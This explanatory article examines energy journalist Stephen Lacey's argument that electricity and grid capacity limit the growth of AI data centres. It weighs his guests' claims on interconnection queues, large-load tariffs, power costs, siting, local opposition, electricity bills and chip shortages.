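# Stephen Lacey on electricity and the grid as a limit on AI computing

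## Who is Stephen Lacey, and what does he say limits AI?

Stephen Lacey is an energy journalist, podcast host, and co-founder and executive editor of the news company Latitude Media. Since 2024 his shows have presented electricity as the main limit on how fast companies can expand the computing behind artificial intelligence (AI). The argument covers data centres, the buildings full of servers where companies develop and run AI models, and the power plants, wires and substations that must supply them. As a reporter, Lacey states the problem and then mostly interviews people who buy, sell or finance power professionally.

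Lacey has made podcasts since 2006, according to XE Network's *Guest* page. Canary Media's *Stephen Lacey* lists earlier editing jobs at Renewable Energy World, Climate Progress and Greentech Media. At Greentech Media he hosted *The Interchange* and *The Energy Gang*, a roundtable on the clean energy business. He worked on the roundtable for eight years with its other regulars, Jigar Shah and Katherine Hamilton, according to Latitude Media's *The Green Blueprint*. He also co-founded a podcast company, Post Script Media, and hosted *The Carbon Copy*, a news-analysis show made in partnership with Canary Media, according to his speaker biography at Intersolar, a solar trade event.

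Latitude Media says it provides news, research and events for investors, utilities and energy innovators. In February 2025 it launched *Open Circuit*, a weekly discussion that reunited the three *Energy Gang* hosts. The company also runs Transition-AI, a conference series on AI's energy needs. Lacey recorded live episodes at its conferences in Boston in June 2025 and in San Francisco on 13 and 14 April 2026.

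### How the claim developed

The claim began as the title of a 2024 episode of *The Carbon Copy*, Latitude Media's *Energy is now the ‘primary bottleneck’ for AI*. The quotation marks suggest that Lacey was borrowing the phrase. In a description more cautious than the title, the producers note that internet traffic had grown more than 500-fold in 25 years while data centres' electricity use stayed flat, and they ask whether the new alarm is justified. Much of their worry was about climate, because utilities wanted to build gas plants for data centres just when the grid was supposed to be moving away from fossil fuels.

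By February 2025 Lacey himself was saying that power limits AI. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had just pledged $500 billion to Stargate, a planned network of AI data centres. In the same week the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that, in Lacey's telling, matched American ones with a tenth of the computing power and energy. Technology and utility stocks fell days later, as investors asked whether so many data centres were needed. Lacey thought the demand would come anyway. Technology companies were on course to spend $1.3 trillion on data centres over five years, he said in an episode that Latitude Media published that month, "and the biggest bottleneck is power." But he had not settled what kind of shortage this was. A few minutes later he asked Shah whether the problem was grid capacity or available energy.

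Lacey's wording became broader in January 2026, when he opened the year's first episode by saying, "The grid has become the central bottleneck for economic growth" (Latitude Media, 2026). Three months later, on stage at Transition-AI in San Francisco, he called electricity "the limiting factor in the race to build super intelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The episode, which Latitude Media also transcribed, includes jokes about the confident newcomers to energy whom he calls "electro bros".

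These statements differ in both what is scarce and what the shortage holds back. In the first, energy limits AI; in the second, power limits spending on data centres; in the third, the grid limits the whole economy; and in the fourth, electricity limits superintelligence. The April statement is by far the strongest claim. A shortage of grid connections could delay many data centres without slowing the best-funded AI developers, who can outbid everyone else for the sites that do have power. Lacey made all three spoken statements while introducing an episode, before any discussion, so they are premises for a conversation, and support for them has to come from the guests or elsewhere.

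Lacey's guests do not always support the view that electricity limits AI. On the same San Francisco stage, Shah complained that the industry was telling him two stories, one about data centres waiting to be built and one about a shortage of chips to put in them. He put the data centres that a year's chips could fill at roughly 16 gigawatts, and asked why anyone was talking about 32. If chips run out first, electricity is not the limiting factor, at least for that year. Lacey replied that this made sense but did not explain why communities were so angry, and moved on.

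In his work from the autumn of 2026, Lacey gives public consent and electricity bills much of the attention he gave to scarcity in 2025, though he announces no change of mind. *Utilities and Big Tech lost trust. How can they earn it back?* (Lacey, 2026) presented a "new playbook" that ranged from grid utilisation (the average share of the grid's capacity in use over the year) to batteries spread around the network. In *AI and climate* (Lacey, 2026), he talked to the researcher Priya Donti about shifting narratives around AI for climate. His episode of 10 November was titled "Did energy prices break MAGA?" Over the summer the show had already covered a data centre moratorium in New York and a pause in Texas. His interest in utilisation suggests that he sees part of the answer in the existing grid.

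### The people he talks to, and what they sell

Shah is a clean energy investor and co-managing partner of the firm Multiplier. He ran the Loan Programs Office at the US Department of Energy under President Biden. He has a financial interest in the technologies that data centres might buy. Hamilton co-founded and chaired 38 North Solutions, a clean energy policy consultancy that has advertised on the podcast. She retired around the end of 2025.

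Caroline Golin replaced her. Golin worked at Google from 2018 to 2025, ending as global head of energy market development and innovation. By April 2026 she was chief growth and policy officer at NRG, which owns power plants and sells electricity. NRG gains when capacity is scarce and customers will pay more for it. Brian Janous, who was a guest on the 2024 episode and has often been mentioned on the show since, was Microsoft's vice president for energy before co-founding Cloverleaf Infrastructure. Cloverleaf deals in powered land, meaning sites that data centre builders can buy with access to electricity already arranged or expected. These sites are worth more when power is harder to get.

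Latitude earns money from companies on several sides of the question. *Open Circuit*'s sponsors have included FlexGen and On.Energy, which sell battery storage, Sungrow, which makes solar and battery equipment, and Kraken, which sells software to utilities, according to *Explore every episode of the podcast Open Circuit* and the show's transcripts. FlexGen also supports Latitude's newsletter on AI and energy, including Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout*. An in-house agency, Latitude Studios, makes marketing content for energy brands. It produces the podcast *Where the Internet Lives* with Google, and Lacey interviewed a Google engineering executive, Partha Ranganathan, for the podcast in front of an audience. The company advertised the event in Latitude Media's *The efficiency revolution hiding inside Google data centers*. In November 2026 it added a subscription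 research service, which it announced in Latitude Media's *Introducing* (2026). According to his official biography, Lacey's job includes editorial coverage, live events and "creative partnerships".

Such ties are common in trade journalism, and they don't make the claim wrong. Most people who know how long a substation takes to build depend on substations for their living. Their interests also differ, since a battery maker benefits from a power shortage and Google would rather avoid one. But these ties do affect how strong each kind of statement is as evidence.

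Repeated mentions of a power bottleneck are weak evidence that it exists. In an episode labelled as partner content in Latitude Media's *Open Circuit* feed for August 2026, Lacey interviews the head of the turbine maker Arbor Energy, and the blurb describes Arbor's turbine as "a potential answer to the power bottleneck". Latitude Media's *Data centers need to earn their power* (2026) presents the chief executive of Verse on "the flexibility fix for AI's power crunch". Both pieces use the bottleneck as a selling point, and neither independently confirms it.

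First-hand accounts deserve more weight. Golin said in January that when she joined Google, the energy team had six or seven people and she was assigned to work on a sustainability goal. By the time she left, whether Google could get enough energy was "the number one issue" for its whole corporate agenda. Her account is good evidence of what one of the largest buyers believed, but it can't establish how much power the country was short of. Remarks that go against the speaker's interest, or the audience's, also deserve some extra weight, and the show has a fair number of them. Hamilton, who worked in clean energy policy, had called AI's power demand overhyped because she thought solutions were available. At the San Francisco conference, Lacey joked about the number of powered land developers in the room, and Golin then told the audience that many of them did not understand transformers, lines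 or interconnection.

### Energy, capacity and the peak

Lacey's 2025 question to Shah, about capacity or energy, depends on a distinction that the rest of the argument also uses. Energy is the amount of electricity used over time, measured in megawatt-hours. Capacity is the power that can be supplied at a given moment, measured in megawatts. A data centre that draws a constant 100 megawatts uses 100 megawatt-hours in an hour and 876,000 in a year. A technology company can buy enough solar output to match that annual total and still have nothing to run on after dark. Golin conceded that the industry's renewable contracts carried "very little capacity". Shah said that the whole debate is about capacity and that most people from the data centre business still don't see the difference.

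His example was Amazon's deal for power from Talen's Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, runs a market that pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is highest. A plant that commits 1,000 megawatts to a data centre next door produces as much energy as before, but that capacity is no longer available to everyone else when demand peaks, and something has to replace it. Nobody had to think about this for years because, Golin said, the country had built too many power plants between about 2008 and 2012. Data centres used the surplus, while hardly anyone built new plants for about a decade.

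Electricity demand peaks on summer afternoons, when air conditioners run, and on winter mornings and evenings, when people heat their homes. Shah estimated that the grid is constrained for perhaps 100 or 200 hours a year, and even the higher figure is only 2.3% of the time. He said there is plenty of spare capacity during the rest of the year. A data centre that runs day and night adds its full demand during peak hours too, so one new customer can force a utility to build equipment that is partly idle at other times.

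Location matters as well as timing, because a spare megawatt in one region is useful in another only if there is enough transmission, the high-voltage lines and substations that carry electricity over long distances. Shah worried less about data centres' total demand than about it arriving "1000 megawatts at a time in a very specific place". Before such a customer can connect, the utility or grid operator has to study how the new load would affect the network. Projects waiting for that study and for approval make up the interconnection queue. Many are speculative, so the length of a queue is a poor measure of the demand that will appear.

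AI computing uses power mainly for training and inference. Training creates a model by running thousands of chips in step for weeks or months, often on a single site, and their distance from users matters little. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Demand for it rises and falls with the number of users, and some requests need quick answers. Hamilton argued in 2025 that distance matters less for large language models than for older internet services, so companies could break their giant campuses into 200-megawatt blocks and put them where wind farms already have to switch off for lack of customers. Shah answered that such a site would still need eight to twelve hours of battery storage, which would wipe out the saving.

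Shah's own forecast shows how energy and capacity fit together. American data centres, he said in that episode, had doubled their consumption to roughly 170 terawatt-hours a year under Biden and would reach roughly 350 by 2030. (A terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours.) The rise is 180 terawatt-hours a year, and spread evenly over the year's hours it comes to

180 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 0.0205 TW, or about 20.5 gigawatts.

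He also said that customers were credibly signing contracts for about 25 gigawatts of new load, for delivery by 2030. The two figures agree if that load averages about 82% of its maximum (20.5 ÷ 25). At full power around the clock it would use 219 terawatt-hours a year, but data centres usually draw less than they contract for, because they keep a margin for growth and for cooling on the hottest days. Shah's figures are therefore consistent with each other, though his forecast could still be wrong. In the same conversation Lacey cited an upper estimate of 50 gigawatts from the consultancy McKinsey, which at the same 82% would add about 360 terawatt-hours a year, twice Shah's increase. Utilities have to plan for the full 25 or 50 gigawatts rather than the average, unless the customers have agreed to use less when the grid is strained.

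## Which part of the power system is short?

In a February 2025 Latitude Media episode, Lacey asked Shah whether capacity or energy was short. Shah pointed to the 100 or 200 hours a year when the grid is strained. He said a data centre could cut its own demand in those hours, or somebody could install batteries or diesel generators. He thought the technical problem was solvable and worried more about who would pay.

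By April 2026 he was blunter, telling a San Francisco audience in a live Latitude Media episode that the country was short of wires and always had been. "We are not short generation in this country," he said. Golin agreed about the near term, when the problem is full lines and congestion. In the longer term she expects the country to need new generation too, both large plants on the transmission system and smaller ones on local networks.

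### Wires or power plants

Shah has decent evidence. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), the country has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to deliver it. Congestion and similar inefficiencies cost American grids $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before, because operators had to run expensive local plants when full lines blocked power from cheaper ones. The utility group AEP, which serves much of Ohio, told PJM that a lack of transmission capacity was preventing customers from signing contracts. AEP earns money by building lines, so it has a reason to say this. But it had also stopped accepting new data centre connections in 2023, which a utility with spare capacity would be unlikely to do.

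Figures in the same Works in Progress article count against him. In 2025 PJM could not buy enough future generating capacity to cover its projected demand. ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, forecasts a shortfall in the summer of 2028. Holly Adams, head of energy at the data centre developer Beale Infrastructure, gave Lacey a local example in an on-stage Latitude Media interview, also recorded in April 2026. A public utility near Tulsa would let Beale have its last spare capacity only if Beale found power plants or batteries to replace it. She said every utility she deals with has run out of spare capacity, though in different ways.

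The two shortages partly overlap, because a new power plant can't supply the grid until it is connected. PJM's suppliers paid $14.7 billion for capacity in 2025, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier, while many gigawatts of renewable projects had been waiting in its connection queue for five years or more. Works in Progress estimates that connecting just 30% of those projects would have saved 63% of the cost.

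So Shah's claim holds for energy over a whole year, and probably for the first obstacle a developer meets at most sites, but it is too strong for peak hours in PJM or Texas. Golin's version fits the record better, and forecasts support it. NERC, the North American reliability watchdog, expects summer peak demand to rise by more than 224 gigawatts in ten years, a projection 69% higher than the one it made a year earlier, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*. The reliability of such forecasts depends on how many of the planned data centres are real.

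### How a data centre gets power

A data centre developer starts by finding land near a high-voltage line. Ian Black, head of energy at the data centre owner Digital Realty, who shared the stage with Adams, said this step now causes trouble because the buyer has to commit before anyone has checked whether the site can have power. Options on data centre land last 60 to 90 days, and the land costs far more than land for solar or wind. A solar or wind developer pays a small sum for an option that lasts five to seven years, and buys only after signing a grid connection agreement. Large campuses also have fewer possible sites, because a gigawatt of demand needs a 345 or 500 kilovolt line, while data centres used to connect at much lower voltages.

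Engineers then study the new load by adding it to a computer model of the network at peak demand and looking for lines or transformers that would overload. They estimate what the upgrades would cost, and the customer decides whether to go on. Black had been waiting two years for a Texas utility to produce such a study, and he called the state's utilities "really overwhelmed". Withdrawals make the backlog worse. Each study assumes that earlier projects will pay for the upgrades assigned to them, so when one drops out, engineers may have to redo the studies for later projects. Works in Progress cites a 242-megawatt wind farm whose upgrade bill rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after it had started running.

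In Texas, requests to connect to the grid outgrew the process for handling them. In October 2025, data centres were seeking 143.5 gigawatts of connections, more than the 85.9-gigawatt record demand for the whole ERCOT grid. Walton (2026) reports in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* that the queue had reached 438 gigawatts, almost 90% of it data centres, by June 2026, when the state approved a plan to study large customers in batches.

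In August, Governor Greg Abbott paused new data centre connections in Texas and ordered an audit of the queue, which had grown to an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, 2026). The audit covers 250 to 300 projects with 200 gigawatts of demand (ABC13 Houston, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*, 2026). The research firm BNEF warned that it could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centres and cost their developers up to $15 billion (Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026). ERCOT aimed to finish by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, 2026). These projects are waiting because officials doubt the queue is accurate, whether or not the wires could serve them.

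A project that gets through its study may then wait for upgrades. In a spring 2026 episode from Latitude Media, Golin illustrated a pattern with a hypothetical utility that tells a customer the local network is 50 megawatts short and the connection will take six years, when a request 200 megawatts smaller could connect tomorrow. The pattern makes sense because a line or transformer has a fixed rating, and exceeding it slightly can require the same construction as exceeding it by a lot.

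Golin also described a project of several gigawatts, from her time at Google, that was held up by a shortage of 200 megawatts. It was stuck until someone at the utility realised that work on three pieces of the local distribution network might free that amount, which nobody had suggested before. Some of the delay therefore comes from how utilities look for solutions.

Upgrades need equipment, especially transformers, which change the voltage, and circuit breakers, which cut the current when something fails. Adams orders transformers years ahead, often before she has chosen a site, and picks models that would fit several. She said supply had become "a little bit better" over the previous six months. Black was warier of the apparent improvement. Renewable developers are selling spare transformers and production slots, but equipment designed for a solar farm may not work at a data centre.

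Gas turbines appear to be in shorter supply. Shah said in April that the owner of a broken turbine would go to the back of a five-year queue at the manufacturer GE Vernova, though he was arguing against off-grid data centres at the time. Adams also said turbine lead times were long, and that her company was using renewables as a bridge until gas plants arrive, the reverse of what people in her field used to expect. Gas projects in American connection queues grew from 247 to 305 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). That growth gives little reason to expect turbine orders to slow, though it doesn't measure delivery times.

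The last step is connecting to the grid, which may come with conditions. Rob Gramlich, president of the consultancy Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that utilities generally won't connect customers they can't serve reliably. Data centres may therefore wait years for full service, or accept a provisional connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained. AI training is also technically difficult to serve because its demand can swing sharply within seconds. Shah claimed that utilities had ordered some new data centres to switch off as soon as they started. Lacey had not heard of this. Golin confirmed that demand swings this way but did not confirm the shutdowns.

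### Speculative requests and the tariffs that filter them

Peter Freed, formerly Meta's director of energy strategy, now advises utilities and technology companies. He told Lacey in the February 2025 episode that utilities first want help working out how much of the demand is real. He had never seen so much speculation in 15 years around the business. Electricity demand had been flat for about two decades, utilities had welcomed any big customer, and in many places the queue was a spreadsheet on somebody's computer. Freed said that system could not cope once "two people and their dog in a pickup truck" decided to become data centre developers.

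Freed also said he knew that developers were making duplicate requests. A company that wants one 500-megawatt site may apply in three places and build wherever it gets the best answer. The utilities then receive requests for 1,500 megawatts, and a forecast that adds up their queues counts the same servers three times. Slow studies encourage this because a developer who expects to wait years has more reason to apply early and in several places.

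Utilities have responded with large-load tariffs, which are special terms for very big customers that often include deposits and minimum payments. When Lacey raised the subject in 2025, AEP had proposed that data centres in Ohio pay for at least 85% of their predicted demand even if they used less. The state regulator, PUCO (2025), adopted a settlement on the tariff that July. The 85% now applies to contracted capacity for up to 12 years, according to Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). A customer that contracts for 500 megawatts and uses 200 must pay for 425.

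Other terms also discourage speculative applications. The tariff covers sites above 25 megawatts, and a customer that leaves early owes three years of payments, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. A customer without very good credit must also post collateral worth half its minimum charges. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement.

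On paper, the tariff sharply reduced demand. AEP Ohio had reported 30,000 megawatts of potential new demand. Developers of only about 13,000 megawatts would pay for an engineering study, and they signed contracts for 5,642 megawatts, which is 81% less than the original figure, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disputes the 30,000 figure, saying that AEP gave it to the media and never used it for planning, which would mean the tariff removed demand that nobody had been planning to serve.

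Speculation accounted for only part of AEP Ohio's queue. The utility had already signed contracts for 12,219 megawatts before the tariff, which brings the filtered total to almost 18,000 megawatts. Its Ohio customers' combined peak has been between 8,000 and 10,500 megawatts in recent years.

Black said utilities elsewhere keep showing him graphs of applicants falling by 80% after they began to demand financial security. He didn't name the utilities, so Ohio may be among them. Utility Dive counts 77 tariffs of this kind in place or pending across 36 states. Regulators approved 29 in 2025, compared with 14 in the previous seven years. Experts interviewed by Utility Dive thought it was too early to say whether the tariffs work as intended. A minimum payment tests whether a developer has money, but a developer with money may not have a customer. E3's *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (2026) points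 out that minimum payments can also burden genuine projects, because a site that fills up gradually pays for capacity it can't yet use.

Black, who spent 15 years in renewables, says the data centre business reminds him of renewable energy in 2014. At that time, PJM and MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, were trying to clear their queues with the same deposits and the same preference for projects that were ready. He tells utilities to look at the results. The queues kept growing, and in 2023 the federal regulator had to order a much broader reform.

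The figures support his view. The backlog of power plants and storage waiting to connect to the grid peaked at nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and has since fallen to 2,061, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory data that the American Public Power Association summarised in July 2026. The seven largest grid operators removed 460 gigawatts between 2023 and 2026, a drop that Wilson (2026) attributes mainly to queue reforms. But plants that started up in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, by Interconnection.fyi's count. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had withdrawn. Even after developers sign a connection agreement, more than 40% of capacity drops out.

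If Ohio's new contracts failed at that rate, fewer than 3,400 of the 5,642 megawatts would appear. The exit fees should keep more of the contracts in place. But Black puts the cost of a data centre at $10 to $13 a watt and solar with storage at about $2, so a deposit that would deter a solar developer is a much smaller part of a data centre's budget.

### Two-year plans and 30-year assets

Golin and Janous both saw inside technology companies that these companies plan over much shorter periods than utilities do, a problem deposits don't solve. In the spring episode, Golin said that AI chips go out of date in 18 months to two years and that a company like Google could forecast its computing needs about two years ahead at best. Utilities plan power over 30 years. She said a company will ask what power is available within two years, hear that there is none, and come back two years later with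 the same question. If it had placed an order the first time, some of that power would be on its way.

Janous still gets calls from chief executives who want a site with power in 12 months, and he tells them no one has one. Gramlich, who isn't associated with either company, describes the same "mismatch in timing" and partly blames the power industry, which was out of practice at building after about 25 years of slow growth.

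The mismatch helps explain why so much money has not ended the shortage sooner. A large plant or line needs a customer who will pay for it over decades. Janous counted 60 to 80 gigawatts of announced mega-projects, most of them without a customer committed for 20 years. Ohio's 12-year contracts help, but they cover less than half the 30 years a utility expects to use an asset. If the data centre closes in year 13, the utility's other customers may have to pay the remaining cost.

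### Does all new power cost $100?

In February 2025, Shah gave one rule of thumb for the cost of solar with batteries and gas backup, new geothermal, new nuclear, gas with or without carbon capture, and even surplus wind with enough storage: "it's all a hundred dollars a megawatt hour". He said the cheap sites had gone. He wanted everyone to accept the $100 figure because it would make other measures worth buying. He complained that the consultancy ICF still valued saved electricity at $30 a megawatt-hour, which makes an efficient cooling system look like a poor investment.

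A rough calculation for a gas plant shows how much the number can move. Shah put construction at up to $2,000 a kilowatt and gas at up to $4 per million British thermal units, the standard unit of heat in the fuel trade. Suppose that financing and repayment take 10% of the construction cost each year, and that the plant burns seven million units per megawatt-hour, typical for an efficient one. If it runs 85% of the time, each kilowatt produces 7.446 megawatt-hours a year:

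$200 ÷ 7.446 + (7 × $4) ≈ $55 per megawatt-hour.

The same plant costs about $104 if it runs only 30% of the time. Maintenance, new pipelines and spare turbines would add to both figures, and Black was already budgeting $2,500 a kilowatt in 2026. A hundred dollars is therefore believable for a gas plant with backup, or for one that runs mostly at peak. The figure varies with how the plant is built and run, and Shah did not explain how he arrived at it.

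His rule also hides the distinction between energy and capacity that he urges everyone else to make. In the same episode he priced four-hour batteries at $800 a kilowatt, less than half the cost of a gas plant that supplies the same power at the peak. The battery generates no electricity and is empty after four hours, so a price per megawatt-hour is little help to a utility choosing between them.

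By spring 2026 the people around Shah were using similar or higher numbers. Golin put the general cost of power over the past five years at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, which is the same $100 a megawatt-hour. Janous talked about mega-projects at $3,500 a kilowatt and doubted that many customers would sign up for 30 years at $150 a megawatt-hour. He said customers care much less about price when they are buying two years of power that arrives soon.

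The arithmetic supports him. A 100-megawatt data centre running constantly would pay about $44 million more a year for power at $150 per megawatt-hour than at $100. The building would cost $1 billion to $1.3 billion at Black's prices. If it stood finished without power for a year, financing at 10% would cost $100 million to $130 million, not counting lost sales.

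## How do power limits affect where and how fast AI companies build?

### Two hundred megawatts or a gigawatt

In a February 2025 Latitude Media episode, Hamilton proposed splitting giant campuses into 200-megawatt blocks. Lacey agreed, saying the United States has few places where anyone could build a data centre of one to five gigawatts because the grid lacks the capacity. Freed, the former Meta strategist, said every hyperscaler had at some point pursued a campus of 800 megawatts or more. The idea had never caught on, he said, because a developer had to secure electricity, water, permits, land and workers in one place. The industry had instead settled on blocks of about 200 megawatts, often two together and occasionally three.

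AI training gave companies a new reason to try building giant data centers, because they believed that more chips in one place would train a better model. Freed thought this was a poor reason. He said he was not a computer scientist, but as far as he knew, no real computer science supported the belief. He guessed that researchers would soon learn to spread a training run over several sites, and that companies would then go back to building in smaller blocks. He predicted a few more giant data centers, like the one Meta was planning in Louisiana, but did not think they would become the usual design.

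Less than two years later, the largest sites are well inside Freed's giant category. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves the AI company Anthropic, first at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. Epoch, a research group, estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. About 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives a range of 740 to 1,450 megawatts for New Carlisle. The figures cover only computing hardware. With Epoch's default allowances for cooling and other uses, the three sites would need about 1,240, 1,320 and 1,150 megawatts, respectively.

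Freed still looks right about the number of giant sites. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 announced campuses above 100 megawatts, and very few sites have passed 800 megawatts. But the largest sites matter more than their number suggests. Freed had mocked Silicon Valley for going from 30,000 chips to asking what a million would do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* expected Colossus 2 to reach the equivalent of 1.4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2026, compared with 100,000 at the leading sites in mid-2024. A large site can run many jobs at once, so its size doesn't show that training needs all those chips in one place.

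Lacey's reason, that the grid has few gigawatt sites to offer, has held up better than his conclusion. According to Uptime Intelligence, the developers of the largest proposals intend to run their own off-grid power, as one would expect if such sites were scarce and companies wanted them anyway. Announced sizes still tend to overstate actual capacity. Shah said in the live Latitude Media episode in April 2026 that a campus advertised at five gigawatts might have 700 megawatts running. The largest plan in Epoch's ranking, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, is for 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

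### Where the sites go

Northern Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, and waits for power there had reached seven years by March 2025, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS found that developers cared far more about how soon they could get electricity than about its price or about land.

Beale Infrastructure built its business on that preference. Its founders looked for smaller markets where utilities expected to have spare capacity in 2027 and 2028, and settled on places such as Tulsa, Tucson and Kansas City. Adams told Lacey in the Latitude Media interview that Beale avoids PJM entirely. The company looks first for spare capacity and then for a community that wants the project. The advantage may not last, because Adams sees little spare capacity left anywhere before 2030.

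Digital Realty has made the opposite choice. It has 52 data centres in PJM and four in downtown Los Angeles, and Black said it would not abandon those places because inference will happen there. He said the company's Seattle buildings handle emergency calls for an area stretching from Boise to Anchorage, and that work can't move to wherever power is cheap. When Digital Realty needs a gigawatt, it starts from a city where it already has customers and looks farther out, as from Seattle to Wenatchee or from Los Angeles to Phoenix. It has no plans for Wyoming or Montana.

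So companies short of power can move training much more easily than inference. Black's company owns many city buildings, which gives him a reason to think inference will stay in them. Hamilton's view that language models tolerate distance suggests that inference could move too. Whether it can probably depends on the service, since a person waiting for a long written report will not notice a few hundredths of a second of network delay.

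### Opposition as a second limit

Beale has given up one Oklahoma site for which it had already arranged power. Residents objected, and Adams said that some local officials saw the benefits but were afraid to vote for the project. She then had to ask the utility whether another of Beale's sites could use the electricity. Politicians in Virginia have told Black much the same: "Nobody votes for me if I say yes to you."

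Lacey told the San Francisco audience that local opposition had led to $64 billion of cancelled projects nationally, citing Data Center Watch, which tracks such campaigns. That total also includes projects that opponents had only delayed. It depends, too, on judging why each project stopped, and Lacey said that equipment shortages had also played a big role in derailing data centres. At Black's construction cost of $10 to $13 a watt, $64 billion would pay for roughly five to six gigawatts. That is a serious loss, but only about a tenth of the capacity that BNEF thought the Texas audit could delay.

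Lacey reported in a June 2026 Latitude Media episode that 71% of Americans polled for the news site Heatmap would oppose a data centre near their home, a shift of 49 points towards opposition in nine months. New York had just become the first state to pass a moratorium on data centres. Lacey called moratoriums "a very bad policy idea" and wanted regulators to make utilities protect other customers instead. His guest Julia Hamm, of the consultancy Ad Hoc Group, said a ban would push construction into other states.

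Both thought the anger was open to negotiation, and they had some evidence. When the think tank Third Way offered voters a list of 17 policies, including grid modernisation and limits on utility profits, a moratorium came 15th. Shah took this to mean that voters feared getting stuck with the bill. Golin said in April that data centres had inherited the cheap power states long gave factories and smelters in return for jobs, and that people were angry because they no longer believed the jobs would come. Some developers have added to the anger. Shah described one in Ashburn, Virginia, who offered 173 households $4 million each, on condition that all of them sold.

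### Have data centres raised electricity bills?

Lacey and Shah publicly disagree about this. Lacey relies on a study of state electricity prices that he discussed in an October 2025 Latitude Media episode. The study, by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, found that growth in demand had slightly lowered average retail prices over the previous five years. Since 2005, generation costs had fallen 35%, but transmission costs had tripled and local distribution costs had more than doubled, as utilities replaced old equipment and protected lines from storms and fires.

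New demand can lower prices because much of a utility's cost is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its network and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so that each carries $100 of network cost. A data centre of about 230 megawatts buys another 2 million. If the utility needs no new equipment to serve it, the cost per megawatt-hour falls:

$1,000 million ÷ 12 million = $83.

If serving it costs another $300 million a year and everyone shares the expense, the figure rises to $108. Golin had seen the cheaper outcome in Virginia, where the utility Dominion won approval for a multibillion-dollar upgrade and new data centres then absorbed the increase.

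In San Francisco six months later, Lacey said that data centres had historically played no part in rising prices and that there was a lot of misinformation about it. Shah disagreed, saying that utilities had raised their five-year investment plans from $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion and that every utility chief executive had told investors data centres were the main reason. Golin agreed with Lacey about the past but said rates would rise if utilities handled the growth badly. A utility can charge the whole cost of a new power plant to the customer who needs it, but problems arise when a data centre bids for the output of an existing plant that other customers already depend on.

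Lacey has the better evidence for the years the study covers. But his own main argument makes that evidence a weak guide to the next few years, because a new customer lowers everyone's costs only while the grid has spare capacity, and he says it no longer does. An average over states and years can also hide a sharp local change, such as the jump in PJM's capacity costs. In June, Shah complicated his own side's case. He said that most of the rate increases at investor-owned utilities came from spending on local distribution, and that large public utilities had kept rates at or below inflation since 2020 while also taking on data centres. If that is right, a household's bill may depend more on who owns its utility than on whether a data centre has opened nearby.

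### The 2027 window

Freed expected the hardest period to begin in 2027. Companies had started many AI projects in earnest in 2024 and would break ground in 2025. He assumed a data centre would take three to four years to build, so the new demand would reach the grid in 2027 and 2028, while cars and heating were also switching to electricity. New nuclear plants could not help before 2032 even if everything went well. Until then, he said, the country would have to get more from its existing grid. He cited estimates that existing gas plants had 100 to 200 gigawatts of headroom, but described this as energy rather than capacity because those plants are already needed when demand peaks.

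Works in Progress reports that ERCOT forecasts a power shortfall for summer 2028, which fits Freed's dates well. But the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Freed expected this to take about twice as long.

That seems to conflict with Janous, who tells callers that nobody has a site with power 12 months away, but Epoch AI counts only from the start of construction. The search for a site and a power supply comes earlier. A developer who has done that work can build quickly while a newcomer finds nothing for sale, so a shortage like this mostly benefits whoever ordered first.

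### Power or chips?

AI computing needs chips and a powered place to put them, and whichever is scarcer limits how fast companies can build. The best documented case of chips waiting for power comes from Microsoft. TechRadar reported in November 2025 that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he had chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He said he lacked "warm shells", which are finished buildings with power and cooling ready for servers, so the problem is partly one of construction. Nadella was also responding to the suggestion that the industry had too much computing, and a power shortage is a more comfortable explanation for unused chips than excess capacity. But few executives volunteer that they have bought expensive equipment they can't use, which makes his statement more believable. CSIS had made the same claim about hyperscalers in general eight months earlier.

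Chips were also scarce in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of two essential inputs, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. They used only about 12% of the most advanced processor wafers, but limited memory and packaging meant that chip makers could not have produced many more AI chips, even if every data centre had had spare power. The industry as a whole could therefore be short of chips even though Microsoft was short of powered buildings.

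In April, Shah complained that he kept hearing about shortages of both power and chips. He added that Nvidia had begun allocating chips to individual data centres it expected to be finished, to stop customers from hoarding them. If he is right, the two shortages are linked, because a company without a powered site also has to wait longer for chips.

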